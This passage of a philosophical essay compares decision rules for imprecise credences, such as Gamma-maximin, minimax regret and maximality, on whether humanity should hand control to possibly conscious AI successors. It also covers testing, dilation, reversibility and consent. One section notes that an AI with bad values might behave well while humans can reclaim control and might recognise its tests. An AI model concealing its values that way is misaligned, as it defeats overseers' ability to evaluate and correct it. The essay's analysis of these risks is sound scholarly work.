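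Even if the successor were certain to be conscious, the credence in good values would have to be at least 0.7 for handover to reach 40 at its worst. If that credence were 0.9, the credence in consciousness would have to be at least 0.5.

### A compromise that is never best

Gamma-maximin can also select an option that isn't best at any probability in the range. Suppose refusal is worth 60 if the AIs are unworthy and 20 if they are worthy, because humans would then be holding good, conscious beings in servitude. Handover is still worth 100 if the AIs are worthy and 0 if they aren't. A compromise that divides control between humans and AIs is worth 40 either way.

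| p | Handover | Refusal | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 56 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 28 | 40 |

The lowest expected values are 10 for handover, 28 for refusal and 40 for the compromise, so Gamma-maximin selects the compromise. But refusal is better than the compromise whenever p is below 0.5, and handover is better whenever p is above 0.4. At least one of them beats the compromise at every value of p, so the compromise isn't E-admissible.

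Schervish and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which Gamma-maximin selects the only one of three options that E-admissibility rejects.

A lottery between handover and refusal does better than the compromise. Suppose a random draw selects handover with probability 2/7 and refusal with probability 5/7. If the AIs are worthy, the lottery is worth 2/7 × 100 + 5/7 × 20 = 300/7, or about 42.9. If they are unworthy, it is worth 5/7 × 60, which is also 300/7. The lottery is therefore worth about 42.9 at every p, while the compromise is worth 40. The lottery works as a hedge because refusal does well when handover does badly.

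If the lottery is available, Gamma-maximin selects it over the compromise. A defender can therefore say that the rule goes wrong only when a better option is missing, and that this is no fault of the rule. That answers the complaint about the lottery, but not the complaint that every credence in the range favours some available option over the compromise. Anyone who thinks a choice should be best on at least one credence in the range has to reject the rule here, but someone who wants a guaranteed level of expected value can accept it.

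### Seidenfeld's criticism

Suppose the compromise is still available after the society holds the draw. If the draw comes up "handover", the society's option has a lowest expected value of 10, so Gamma-maximin selects the compromise. If it comes up "refusal", the lowest expected value is 28, and Gamma-maximin again selects the compromise. Whatever the result, the society abandons a plan that it ranked above the compromise before the draw, even though the draw provides no information about AI.

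Teddy Seidenfeld has criticised Gamma-maximin for this kind of incoherence. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) adapts one of his examples. An event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and a fair coin determines which of two decisions a person will face. In each decision, Gamma-maximin selects a safe option. Before the toss, however, it ranks a plan to take a risky bet in both decisions above the plan to play safe in both.

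A society that foresaw its change of mind would pay to prevent it. Suppose a machine could hold the draw in secret and carry out the result for a fee of 1, leaving an expected value of about 41.9 at every p. An open draw is free, and the society could carry out the result itself. But it expects to choose the compromise after an open draw, so it values the open draw at only 40 and pays for the machine.

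Maximality also has trouble with sequences of choices, since it permits a society to begin a handover and turn back at a loss, though it doesn't require this. Kikuti and colleagues note that when maximality or E-admissibility permits a plan at the start, it never rules out one of that plan's actions at a later step. Gamma-maximin can rule out such an action, and so can require the society to give up the better plan.

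One reply is that the society should choose a plan at the start and carry it out. Kikuti and colleagues reject this policy, partly because someone with limited computing power can't compare every possible plan in advance. That might be a problem in a handover that takes decades, but it isn't with three options and one draw. The harder question is why a society that drew "handover" should go through with an option that might be worth only 10, when it could still have 40 for certain and wants above all to avoid low expected values.

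Another reply is to accept the loss. A cautious society that can't bind itself will settle for 40 instead of 42.9, and the rule's defenders might think caution is worth the difference. The loss is small in this example, but the rule doesn't limit how large it can be.

### Choosing how to choose

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, raise a related objection that doesn't involve a sequence of choices. They imagine someone who doesn't yet know which decision she will face and has to choose in advance what to pick in each, as she might when leaving instructions for a stockbroker. They ask whether using a decision rule to choose these instructions gives the same choices as applying the rule to each decision separately.

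Their example for Gamma-maximin uses Ellsberg's urn, where only the share of red marbles, one third, is known. She will face one of two decisions:

| Decision | Option | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| First | B | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | C | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.3 |
| Second | D | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

Gamma-maximin selects A in the first decision and D in the second. Suppose each decision is equally likely. Whichever colour comes up, instructions to pick A and D are worth an average of 5, since she gets 10 in one decision and 0 in the other, and instructions to pick B and C are worth an average of 6. So Gamma-maximin selects the instructions to pick B and C, even though it would select the other option in each decision.

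The compromise example has the same problem. Suppose people are writing a constitution for a later government that will choose between the compromise and one alternative, which will be handover with probability 2/7 and refusal with probability 5/7. In either case, gamma-maximin selects the compromise, which is worth 40. But instructions to hand over in the first case and refuse in the second are worth about 42.9 at every p, for the same reason as the lottery. The writers would therefore tell the government to do something they would not do in its place, even though the writers and the government have the same values and the same evidence about AI.

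Pettigrew and colleagues call such a theory self-undermining, and argue that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If Gamma-maximin were the true account of rational choice, anything it forbids would be irrational, including the policy of following it. They distinguish this from the case of Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he expects the Sirens to distort his judgement, whereas the person with the urn expects to remain perfectly rational.

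A defender could say that Gamma-maximin applies to ordinary decisions but not to decisions about how to decide. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that its supporters present it as a general rule, and that a choice between sets of instructions has the same structure as some ordinary choice between bets. It would be odd if the right answer depended on how someone described the choice. A defender could also say that people should change their credences when they learn which decision they face, even if this tells them nothing about the world. The instructions and the choices would then agree again, but Pettigrew and colleagues consider this a large concession, and the options on a ballot seem to give no one a reason to change their opinion about AI consciousness.

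I think the reply most relevant to handover is that a society may already know which decision it faces, though a stockbroker's client can't give that reply.

Pettigrew and colleagues accept that someone who is certain of this will not find the rule self-undermining. If the choice between handover and refusal is made once and for all, the objection has little force. It has much more force for people who write constitutions, treaties or instructions for AI systems, because they have to plan for decisions they can't foresee.

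Gamma-maximin is also less defective than the objection may suggest. Schervish and colleagues prove that if it selects each of several bets over not betting, those bets can't add up to a certain loss. Someone who faced both decisions about the urn would end up with a certain gain of 10, although she could have had 12.

### Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across the credal set is smallest. In the version that Seamus Bradley (2015) presents in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, an option's regret at a given probability is the highest expected value available at that probability minus the option's own.

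In the base case, handover's largest regret is 30, at p = 0.1, where refusal is worth 40 and handover 10. Refusal's largest regret is 40, at p = 0.8, so minimax regret selects handover. Under this rule, a missed opportunity counts as much as a loss of the same size, so refusal's predictability doesn't count in its favor.

Minimax regret has the weakness that adding an option it rejects can change which option it selects. Suppose people could also ban AI successors permanently, and the ban would be worth 0 if the successor would have been worthy and 70 if it wouldn't. At p = 0.1 the ban is worth 63, which raises handover's largest regret to 53. Refusal's largest regret is still 40 and the ban's is 66, so the rule now selects refusal instead of handover. A defender can say that it makes sense to regret missing the ban when p is low, because the ban is then a better option. But a government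 could then alter the choice between handover and refusal just by adding proposals to the agenda.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. Kikuti and colleagues interpret the weight on the lowest value as a measure of how much a person dislikes uncertainty about the probabilities. A weight of 1 gives Gamma-maximin, and a weight of 0 gives its optimistic opposite, which looks only at the highest expected value. If the weight is α, handover in the base case is worth

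10α + 80(1 − α) = 80 − 70α.

This exceeds 40 when α is below 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone who weights the best and worst cases equally should hand over, and someone slightly more cautious should refuse. Bradley mentions a proposal to prefer one option to another only if it does better at every weight. That avoids choosing a weight, but it leaves the base case undecided again.

The Hurwicz rule also uses only the two ends of the range. Bradley's example is a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. One bet pays 1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays 1 if the next ten tosses all do. Both have expected values from 0 to 1, so the rule ranks them equally at any weight. But the single-toss bet is at least as likely to win whatever the coin's bias, and usually far more likely. If the ten-toss bet came with a tiny guaranteed bonus, the rule would rank it higher.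 Gamma-maximin has the same flaw, but minimax regret does not.

### Midpoints

It might seem simpler to replace the range with its midpoint. The arithmetic midpoint, 0.45, favours handover.

But the midpoint depends on the scale used. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1/9 and 0.8 to odds of 4. The midpoint in log-odds is halfway between the logarithms of these odds, which gives odds of √(1/9 × 4) = 2/3, or a probability of 0.4. This equals the threshold, so handover and refusal are tied.

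One reason to prefer the log-odds midpoint is that it can be taken before or after updating with the same result. Suppose new evidence doubles the odds of a worthy successor. Doubling the odds at both ends of the range and then taking the log-odds midpoint gives about 0.57, as does doubling the original midpoint's odds of 2/3. With arithmetic midpoints, the order matters: updating the range first gives about 0.54, while updating the midpoint of 0.45 directly gives about 0.62. But the log-odds midpoint is very sensitive to limits near 0. If the lower limit fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the arithmetic midpoint would fall only from 0.45 to 0.40, while the log-odds midpoint would fall from 0.40 to about 0.06.

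The answer also depends on which range we take the midpoint of. In the base case, the arithmetic midpoints of the ranges for consciousness (0.2 to 0.9) and good values (0.5 to 0.89) are 0.55 and 0.695. Their product is about 0.38, which favours refusal. Three reasonable ways of finding the middle of the same beliefs therefore lead to handover, a tie and refusal.

Bradley doubts that reducing a credal set to one number is in the spirit of having imprecise credences. Reducing the set this way also can't explain the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn problem. Someone might still use a midpoint as a convenient summary, but not when the choice depends on how she calculated the midpoint.

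In the base case, minimax regret, the arithmetic midpoint and the Hurwicz rule with equal weights all favour handover. Refusal has a constant value and handover's value rises linearly with p, so each rule favours handover when the middle of the range is above 0.4. Because they share this test, their agreement isn't three separate pieces of support for handover.

### Levi's two-stage rule

Levi's rule first discards every option that isn't E-admissible, then chooses the most secure of those that remain. Security can be measured by lowest expected value, in which case the rule uses Gamma-maximin only to choose among E-admissible options. In the base case, both options are E-admissible. Refusal's lowest expected value is 40 and handover's is 10, so the rule selects refusal.

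In the example with the compromise, Gamma-maximin chooses the compromise because it has the highest minimum expected value, even though no probability function makes it best. This rule discards the compromise because it isn't E-admissible. Refusal's lowest expected value is 28 and handover's is 10, so the rule selects refusal.

However, suppose that handover isn't available at first. The compromise is then better than refusal when p is above 0.5, so it is E-admissible, and the rule selects it because it is more secure. If handover becomes available, the compromise drops out at the first stage and the rule selects refusal, so adding the option to give AIs complete control leads the society to give them no control. Bradley objects to the rule because it allows reversals of this kind. Levi's defenders could answer that the compromise was worth choosing only on the assumption that p is high,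 and that anyone who assumes this should prefer handover once it is available. That explains why the compromise drops out, but the switch to refusal still looks strange.

### When the rules disagree

The rules give these answers in the base case and in the example with the compromise:

| Rule | Base case | With the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | refusal | compromise |
| Minimax regret | handover | compromise |
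| Hurwicz, weight on the worst case below 4/7 | handover | handover |
| Hurwicz, weight on the worst case above 4/7 | refusal | compromise |
| Arithmetic midpoint, 0.45 | handover | handover |
| Log-odds midpoint, 0.40 | tie | refusal |
| Levi's two-stage rule | refusal | refusal |

We can't choose between these rules by comparing their results, because which rule does best depends on p. Pettigrew and colleagues' test avoids this difficulty by judging each theory by its own standards. But passing isn't enough, because, as they point out, a theory that permits every option would pass.

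Bradley compares the rules against several plausible requirements, such as never choosing a dominated option and not reversing a choice because an irrelevant option was added, and finds that every rule more selective than maximality has some flaw. He concludes that people should at least reject dominated options, and that perhaps no rule for imprecise credences selects only options that people can positively endorse. How much a flaw matters depends on the decision. Sensitivity to added options is less worrying if everyone agrees what the options are, and trouble carrying out plans is less worrying if there is only one step.

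A person's role could also give them a reason to use one rule rather than another. Suppose officials have promised to protect the public from futures below a certain level. They have some reason to use Gamma-maximin, because it maximises the expected value they can guarantee on every reasonable credence. But suppose they must instead justify their choice to citizens whose credences run from 0.1 to 0.8. If they choose handover, the most pessimistic citizen can complain that its expected value was 30 lower than that of refusal. If they refuse, the most optimistic citizen can complain of a loss of 40. Officials who want to make the largest complaint as small as possible have a reason to use minimax regret. These are moral views about what officials owe people, and the evidence about AI doesn't show which is right.

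The need for caution is not by itself a reason for Gamma-maximin. If a hostile successor would be catastrophic, the low value assigned to that outcome should already reflect this. Gamma-maximin adds a second kind of caution, about not knowing the probabilities, which needs a defence beyond how terrible the outcome would be.

People can also easily pick a rule because it supports the answer they already want. A fairer test is whether they accept the rule's answers in other cases. Someone who cites Gamma-maximin in favour of refusal should be willing to hand over if human control might be worth as little as 5, and someone who cites minimax regret in favour of handover should be willing to refuse once a permanent ban is among the options.

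## Delay and testing as a third option

The rules that settle the base case disagree about the answer, so people may hope to avoid the choice by waiting until they know more. Refusal seems to allow this because it leaves a society able to hand over control in fifty years, while a handover today may be irreversible.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Here, that benefit depends on learning something before choosing. As the EA Forum's *Value of information* explains, the value of information depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how much better the new decision would be.

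Waiting gains nothing if nobody expects to learn anything. After fifty years, p would still range from 0.1 to 0.8, and handover and refusal would be worth the same as before, minus any loss from the delay. If that loss were 2, a late handover would be worth 100p − 2 and a late decision to refuse for good would be worth 38. Each is worse at every p than making the same choice at the start.

Suppose instead that waiting is free and that researchers have a probability q of developing a perfect test of worthiness. With the test, a society could hand over to a worthy successor and refuse an unworthy one, which is worth 100p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 60p. It also needs a plan in case no test arrives:

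| Plan | Expected value | Smallest gain across the range |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, and refuse if no test arrives | 40 + 60pq | 6q more than permanent refusal |
| Wait, and hand over if no test arrives | 100p + 40q(1 − p) | 8q more than immediate handover |

If people apply maximality to whole plans, even a 1% chance of a test rules out both permanent refusal and immediate handover. But neither waiting plan beats the other at every p, so if the test never arrives, people face the original choice again. They also have to decide when to stop waiting, since waiting forever is the same as refusing.

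In practice, delay has drawbacks. If Adelstein is right that humans would neglect digital minds, those minds might suffer throughout the wait. A less careful country might also hand over control first, which would remove the option that the delay was meant to preserve.

### How accurate a test must be

Suppose a perfect test is available now, and running it lowers the final value by k. Testing first is then worth 40 + 60p − k. This exceeds the value of refusal by 60p − k, which is at least 6 − k (at p = 0.1), and the value of handover by 40(1 − p) − k, which is at least 8 − k (at p = 0.8). Testing therefore beats refusal at every p if k is less than 6, and handover at every p if k is less than 8.

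Real tests are sometimes wrong. Let a be the test's accuracy, meaning that a worthy successor passes with probability a and an unworthy one fails with probability a. The plan is to hand over after a pass and refuse after a fail.

Compared with refusing outright, this plan makes a difference only after a pass. It gains 60 if the successor is worthy and loses 40 if it isn't, so with a free test it beats refusal when

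60pa > 40(1 − p)(1 − a).

This is hardest to satisfy at p = 0.1, where it becomes 6a > 36(1 − a), or a > 6/7. Compared with handing over outright, the plan makes a difference only after a fail. It gains 40 if the successor is unworthy and loses 60 if it is worthy, so it beats handover when

40(1 − p)a > 60p(1 − a).

This inequality is hardest to satisfy at p = 0.8, where it becomes 8a > 48(1 − a), so a must again exceed 6/7, or about 86%.

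The two answers match because the odds of worthiness at each end of the range differ from the threshold odds by a factor of 6. The threshold probability of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 2/3, while the odds are 1/9 at the bottom of the range and 4 at the top. A pass multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, a/(1 − a), and a fail divides them by it. An accuracy of 6/7 gives a likelihood ratio of 6, so a pass raises the bottom of the range exactly to the threshold, and a fail lowers the top exactly to it. A test that is more than 6/7 accurate therefore moves the whole range above the threshold if the result is a pass and below it if the result is a fail.

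| Accuracy | p after a pass | p after a fail | Test beats both options at every p if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.31 to 0.94 | 0.03 to 0.50 | never |
| 90% | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.31 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.17 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 6 |

If a free test is more than 6/7 accurate, maximality requires people to use it before they choose. If the test is only 80% accurate, maximality permits using it but doesn't require it. Following the 80% test is the best plan when p is between about 0.14 and 0.73, but outside that range people would do better to ignore it.

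The required accuracy depends on the limits of the range. If the lower limit were 0.05 instead of 0.1, a pass would need a likelihood ratio of about 12.7 to raise that limit to the threshold, so the test would have to be about 93% accurate.

Several weak tests can together be as accurate as one strong test. If each test is 75% accurate and makes its mistakes independently, researchers can keep testing until passes outnumber fails by two, or fails outnumber passes by two. The combined result is 90% accurate and takes an average of 3.2 tests. This calculation doesn't hold if the AI recognises the tests, because their mistakes are then not independent.

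Testing a successor requires building it, which could be dangerous. Suppose an accident during testing could leave a future worth 0. Then even a perfect test beats both handover and refusal at every p only if the chance of such an accident is below 1/11, or about 9%.

### When the accuracy is unknown

So far, everyone has known how accurate the test is. Now imagine someone whose credence in worthiness is exactly 0.5, but who knows only that the test's accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.9. A test with an accuracy below 0.5 is wrong more often than it is right. This could happen if examiners marked down an AI with good values for admitting moral doubts, and passed an AI with bad values because it told them what they wanted to hear.

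Her credence starts at 0.5. After a pass, it equals the test's accuracy, so it ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. After a fail, it equals one minus the accuracy, so it ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Either result turns her single number into a wide range, an effect called dilation.

Suppose she follows Gamma-maximin, which looks only at the lowest expected value. Before the test, handover is worth 50 and refusal 40, so she would hand over. After a pass, handover could be worth as little as 20, and after a fail as little as 10, so she refuses either way. By her starting credence, taking the test lowers her expected value by 10 even if running it uses no resources, and she would accept any smaller loss to avoid it.

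She can have this problem even if she is sure that the test isn't misleading. Suppose she knows only that its accuracy, a, is between 0.5 and 0.9. She would hand over after a pass and refuse after a fail. That plan is worth 20 + 50a, which could be as low as 45, so she would still rather hand over without testing. She would welcome the test only if she knew that its accuracy was above 0.6, because a fail would then always bring her credence below 0.4.

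Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help. If the AI passed two tests with the same unknown accuracy, between 0.2 and 0.9, her range would widen to between about 0.06 and 0.99. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some statistical models dilation occurs even in the limit, as data accumulate. She needs evidence about the test itself, such as its results on AIs whose values researchers already know. It is hard to see which AIs could be used to check a test for consciousness in this way.

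Dilation can look like a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences. The philosopher Roger White makes this objection with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He takes a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. He writes whichever is true, the claim or its negation, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He hides which side is which and tosses the coin, and you see it land with the claim face up. Your credence in heads was exactly 0.5 and now ranges from 0 to 1, although seeing the claim seems to give you no evidence about heads.

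If you were confident that the claim was true, seeing it face up would be strong evidence for heads, and if you were confident that it was false, it would be strong evidence for tails. So seeing the claim is relevant to how the coin landed, even though you don't know which way to take the evidence. Testing a successor has the same structure, because an AI that passes is worthy if and only if the test was right about it.

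White also argues that if you know your credence will be a wide range tomorrow, whatever you learn, you should already have that range today. But the range doesn't show which credence each member of the credal set holds, and that depends on the test result. If we picture the set as a committee, a member who thinks the test is 90% accurate moves to 0.9 after a pass and 0.1 after a fail, while a member who thinks it is 20% accurate moves to 0.2 after a pass and 0.8 after a fail. Each member's starting credence of 0.5 is the average of her two possible later credences, so none of them is updating badly. I think this is a good defence of dilation as a way of updating beliefs, though paying to avoid a free test still seems just as strange.

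### Whether free evidence can be bad

A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that someone with precise credences would never give up anything to avoid free evidence. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) explain why. Without the evidence, you choose the option that is best on average. With it, you can choose the best option after each possible result, so your average value can't be lower. For example, suppose your credence that the successor is worthy is 0.5 and you know that the test is 90% accurate. Half the time the successor passes, and handover is then worth 90. The other half it fails, so you refuse and get 40. The average is 65, compared with 50 for handing over untested.

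The theorem assumes that you will update your credences in the standard way and that the evidence doesn't change your options or the value of their outcomes. Being told who the murderer is in *Murder on the Orient Express* violates the second assumption, because it spoils the book. Testing an AI would also violate it if the test made a conscious AI suffer or taught it to distrust people.

Good's theorem can fail with imprecise credences. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns contain ten marbles each, and ten of the twenty marbles are black. A fair coin selects an urn, and you can take a bet that wins 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 otherwise. The chance of black is 0.5, so the bet is worth 1. If you first learn which urn the coin selected, your credence in black dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1. Under Gamma-maximin you would then decline the bet, so you would pay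 almost 1 to avoid learning which urn it was. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) had already pointed out the conflict between dilation and Good's theorem in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*.

Bradley and Steele argue that a committee member wants to learn only if she controls what happens next, so Good's theorem doesn't imply that all the members should want to learn, even though each has a precise credence. In the successor example, the member who trusts the test would hand over after a pass, which she values at 65. The member who thinks it is 20% accurate would hand over after a fail, which she values at 60. Both prefer their own plan to an untested handover, which is worth 50. But they know that a committee using Gamma-maximin will refuse after either result, so they agree not to test.

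Maximality does better. Bradley and Steele prove that it never requires anyone to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits this. After each result, the option that is best according to a given credence function in the agent's set is still permissible. The agent might always choose that option, in which case learning would be at least as good as not learning, according to that function. Since this is true of every function in the set, avoiding the evidence isn't certain to be better according to any of them. The same holds for E-admissibility.

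Bradley and Steele conclude that we should give up the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational, and keep only the weaker principle that rationality should never require it. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better. This concession matters because a society following maximality could skip a free test before an irreversible handover without breaking its own rule. Skipping the test is less troubling when it might be only 20% accurate, since people who trusted such a test could end up worse off.

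A Gamma-maximin chooser could also avoid the loss by deciding in advance to hand over regardless of the test result, which keeps the value at 50. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, argue that people with sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. But a society that ignored the result would have to hand over even if the AI had just failed its test, which few governments could defend in public.

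Gathering evidence isn't always safe with precise credences either. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who aren't sure they will update correctly can be rationally required to reject free and relevant evidence. Suppose a government has a precise credence of 0.8 and a test that is 60% accurate. A fail should lower its credence only to about 0.73, which still favours handover. But if officials would treat any fail as final, testing is worth 65.6, compared with 80 for handover without a test. The government would then have good reason to avoid the test unless it could get officials to interpret the results correctly.

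Uncertain evidence doesn't always cause this problem. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to some cases in which people aren't sure what they have observed, using likelihood ratios to represent the evidence. So an inspector who is unsure whether an AI's answer counts as a pass may still be worth consulting. The successor example is difficult because nobody can say which likelihood ratio is right.

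### When evidence can't narrow the range

Belief inertia, in which no amount of evidence narrows a range, is easiest to see when p ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a successor passes a test that multiplies the odds of worthiness by a million. Credences of 0 and 1 don't change. Every credence in between rises, but a credence of about one in a million rises only to 0.5, and smaller ones end up lower still, so the range is still 0 to 1. No inconclusive evidence can change this, so under maximality the choice between handover and refusal would never be settled.

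Tests of consciousness are likely to be inconclusive. Shiller and colleagues think it is too early to treat any observable indicator as necessary or sufficient for consciousness, even on a single theory. Checking all 206 of their indicators could therefore leave a credence range of 0 to 1 unchanged.

Walley, the main advocate of maximality, was not troubled by this. He thought a range from 0 to 1 is a trivial model of complete ignorance, which we shouldn't expect to be useful, and that ranges close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions. But reaching those conclusions may take extremely good evidence. If p ranged from 0.001 to 0.999, a test would have to be more than 99.93% accurate to move the whole range to one side of 0.4 after either result.

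Narrower ranges can also be inert, as Vallinder proves for a coin of unknown bias. His result would apply to AI successors if people had to learn how often a training method produces worthy ones. Suppose the initial credence that the next AI will be worthy ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and researchers somehow establish that 500 of 1,000 AIs trained this way were worthy. The credal set might include credence functions that barely respond to this evidence, even though it seems to strongly support a credence near 0.5. One function might start at 0.17 and give that value as much weight as if it were based on 10,000 earlier cases. After the 1,000 new cases, its credence would rise only to 0.2. If the set includes functions with every degree of resistance to evidence, it will still contain every credence between 0.1 and 0.8, however many AIs the researchers examine.

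The obvious remedy is to leave out the most stubborn members. If no member gave her initial opinion more weight than 100 cases, the range after the 1,000 AIs would be about 0.46 to 0.53, and handover would be the better choice throughout that range. Vallinder objects that the evidence doesn't determine how stubborn a member may be. People adopt imprecise credences to avoid judgements that go beyond the evidence, and limiting stubbornness is such a judgement. Joyce accepts inertia in the coin case for a similar reason, because someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how the tosses should change her opinion.

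Vallinder thinks the problem spreads to almost all our beliefs. He thinks the only constraints Joyce can impose before we have any evidence allow every credence strictly between 0 and 1 for any claim that could be true or false. If we have to include all these credences, we begin with inert ranges about nearly everything. He concludes that people who favour imprecise credences must let the initial set be partly a matter of choice, which makes their view closer to ordinary subjective probability than they had hoped.

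Others think the problem is more limited. Susanna Rinard argues that a range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief, and Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. Another approach, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to drop members who considered the evidence very improbable before it arrived. Suppose p ranges from 0 to 1, a successor passes a test that is 90% accurate, and we drop every member who gave a pass less than half the probability that the most optimistic member gave it. The remaining credences run from 0.875 to 1, so a single pass settles the choice in favour of handover. If we dropped only members who gave a pass less than a tenth of that probability, we would drop none and the range would stay at 0 to 1, so whether to hand over would depend on the choice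 of cut-off.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, also worries that inertia may make people's credences depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after they got the evidence. Two governments with the same test results could then disagree about handover only because one heard of a certain theory of consciousness before the tests and the other heard of it afterward.

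Inertia is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who makes the range as wide as possible and then promises to decide after seeing the evidence. I don't think it is a reason to reject the base case, because a test of known accuracy can move its range.

### If consciousness can't be tested

Shiller and colleagues expect that people will have to make policy decisions about AI systems within several years, but aren't optimistic that consciousness science will reach a consensus by then. Values may be easier to test. Suppose that researchers have a perfect test for good values but none for consciousness, and that good values are equally likely in conscious and unconscious successors. As before, the credence in consciousness, c, ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and the credence in good values, g, from 0.5 to 0.89.

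If people hand over only after a pass, the plan is worth 100cg + 40(1 − g). This is better than an untested handover by 40(1 − g), which is at least 4.4. So if running the test lowers the plan's value by less than 4.4, maximality rules out handing over without it. A failed test shows that people should refuse, but a pass doesn't settle the choice, because handover is then worth 100c, which could be anything from 20 to 90, while refusal is still worth 40.

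More time won't help if science can never determine whether an AI is conscious, but people could try to make the successor's consciousness matter less. Suppose a successor with good values but no consciousness would be worth at least 25, perhaps because a large human population would flourish under its government. Handover after a pass would then be worth at least 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40, even at the lowest credence in consciousness, 0.2. If c could be as low as 0, the unconscious successor would have to be worth at least 40 to guarantee the same minimum. Laws and treaties could protect the human population even if nobody can find out whether the AI is conscious.

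### Whether a handover could be reversed

The case for delay is strongest if handover is permanent. If people could undo it, they might hand over first and learn from the results. According to Forethought, Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed whether a handover should be reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast". One reason to make it irreversible is that frightened or selfish people might take control back from a successor that was governing well.

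The power to reverse a handover helps only if people are more likely to use it on an unworthy successor. Suppose they would take control back half the time whatever the successor was like, and that doing so restored the full 40. A worthy successor would then be worth 70 on average and an unworthy one 20, and the threshold would still be (40 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 0.4. But if they took control back from 90% of unworthy successors and only 10% of worthy ones, those values would be 94 and 36, the same as with a free test of 90% accuracy before handover. Handover would then be better than refusal at every p in the range.

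This assumes that people could recover everything. If they got back only 30, because the successor had dismantled institutions or used up resources, the threshold would be about 0.2, and the base range would include it again. Human skills could also decline, because officials who only review an AI's proposals get little practice at making large decisions themselves. They might eventually be unable to resume control even if they still had the legal right to do so.

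A period of AI government could reveal a lot about a successor's competence, but it might not reveal whether the successor was conscious. It would also provide incomplete evidence about the successor's values, because an AI with bad values has a reason to behave well as long as humans can take back control. Humans may discover those values only after they have lost that ability.

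## Reasons beyond expected value

If no test can move the whole range of credences to one side of the threshold, a society may look for some other reason to hand over or refuse. Herlitz (2019), in *Cluelessness and rational choice*, gives similar advice to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can but often can't tell which option would do more. He thinks they should accept that their view only partly determines what they ought to do, and use a further method for the rest, rather than become sceptics.

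A further reason could act as a constraint, which rules out an option however good its consequences. If it isn't a constraint and people add it to the values of the options, it has to be worth more than 30 or 40 to settle the base case, as with the bonuses. Even a slight reason is enough if people consult it only after expected value has failed to give an answer.

Consulting a reason only at this second stage can make the choice as sensitive to the lower limit of the range as it is under Gamma-maximin. A slight reason to refuse would determine the choice if that limit were 0.39 but would play no role if the limit were 0.41.

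### Consent

Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build more sovereign AI systems. One could go further and claim that nobody may hand over the future without the agreement of the people alive today.

If acting without people's agreement only lowers the value of handover, maximality still permits handover unless the loss is more than 40. But people often treat consent as a constraint. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would certainly save the patient's life. Similarly, a government might have no right to hand over control against people's wishes, even if it knew that the successor was worthy. If people agreed, the constraint would no longer rule out handover, and the choice in the base case would be as open as before.

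Treating consent as a second-stage reason works badly. Suppose a government can refuse, hand over after a worldwide vote, or hand over by decree. The vote uses time and resources worth 5, so handover after a vote is worth 100p − 5. Handover after a vote is the most legitimate of the three options, and handover by decree is the least.

If the only options are refusal and handover after a vote, neither is better at every p, so the government chooses the vote because it is more legitimate. If the decree is also an option, it is better than handover after a vote by 5 at every p, so maximality rules out the vote before anyone considers legitimacy. That leaves refusal and the decree, and the government refuses. It has dropped a plan that people would have approved, only because it could also have acted without their consent. Levi's two-stage rule allows similar reversals. Here the government can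 avoid the problem by ruling out the decree before comparing expected values, as a constraint would require.

A constraint must also specify who has to agree. Unanimity would give each of more than eight billion people a veto, while a simple majority could give away control that belongs equally to the minority. Future generations can't agree to either handover or refusal.

Adelstein replies that refusal may exclude far more beings from power than handover would. If digital minds had political rights, they would eventually make almost every decision because there would be so many of them. Humans could therefore prevent handover only by denying them those rights. He sees this kind of handover as an extension of the liberal tradition.

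Adelstein also doubts that everyone has a right to take part in decisions of this size. People already elect representatives to decide for them, and few object that children can't vote. Nobody thinks cancer researchers need the approval of people who know nothing about cancer before choosing which treatments to develop. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only as a means to good decisions.

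Even if it is bad in itself for humans to lose their say, he thinks the number of digital minds that would benefit outweighs this. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns against taking the figure literally. He concludes that handover would, in expectation, greatly benefit billions of beings for every human who lost political power. With numbers this large, it hardly matters that the credence in consciousness is imprecise, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the minds are conscious would leave an expected billion conscious minds for every human.

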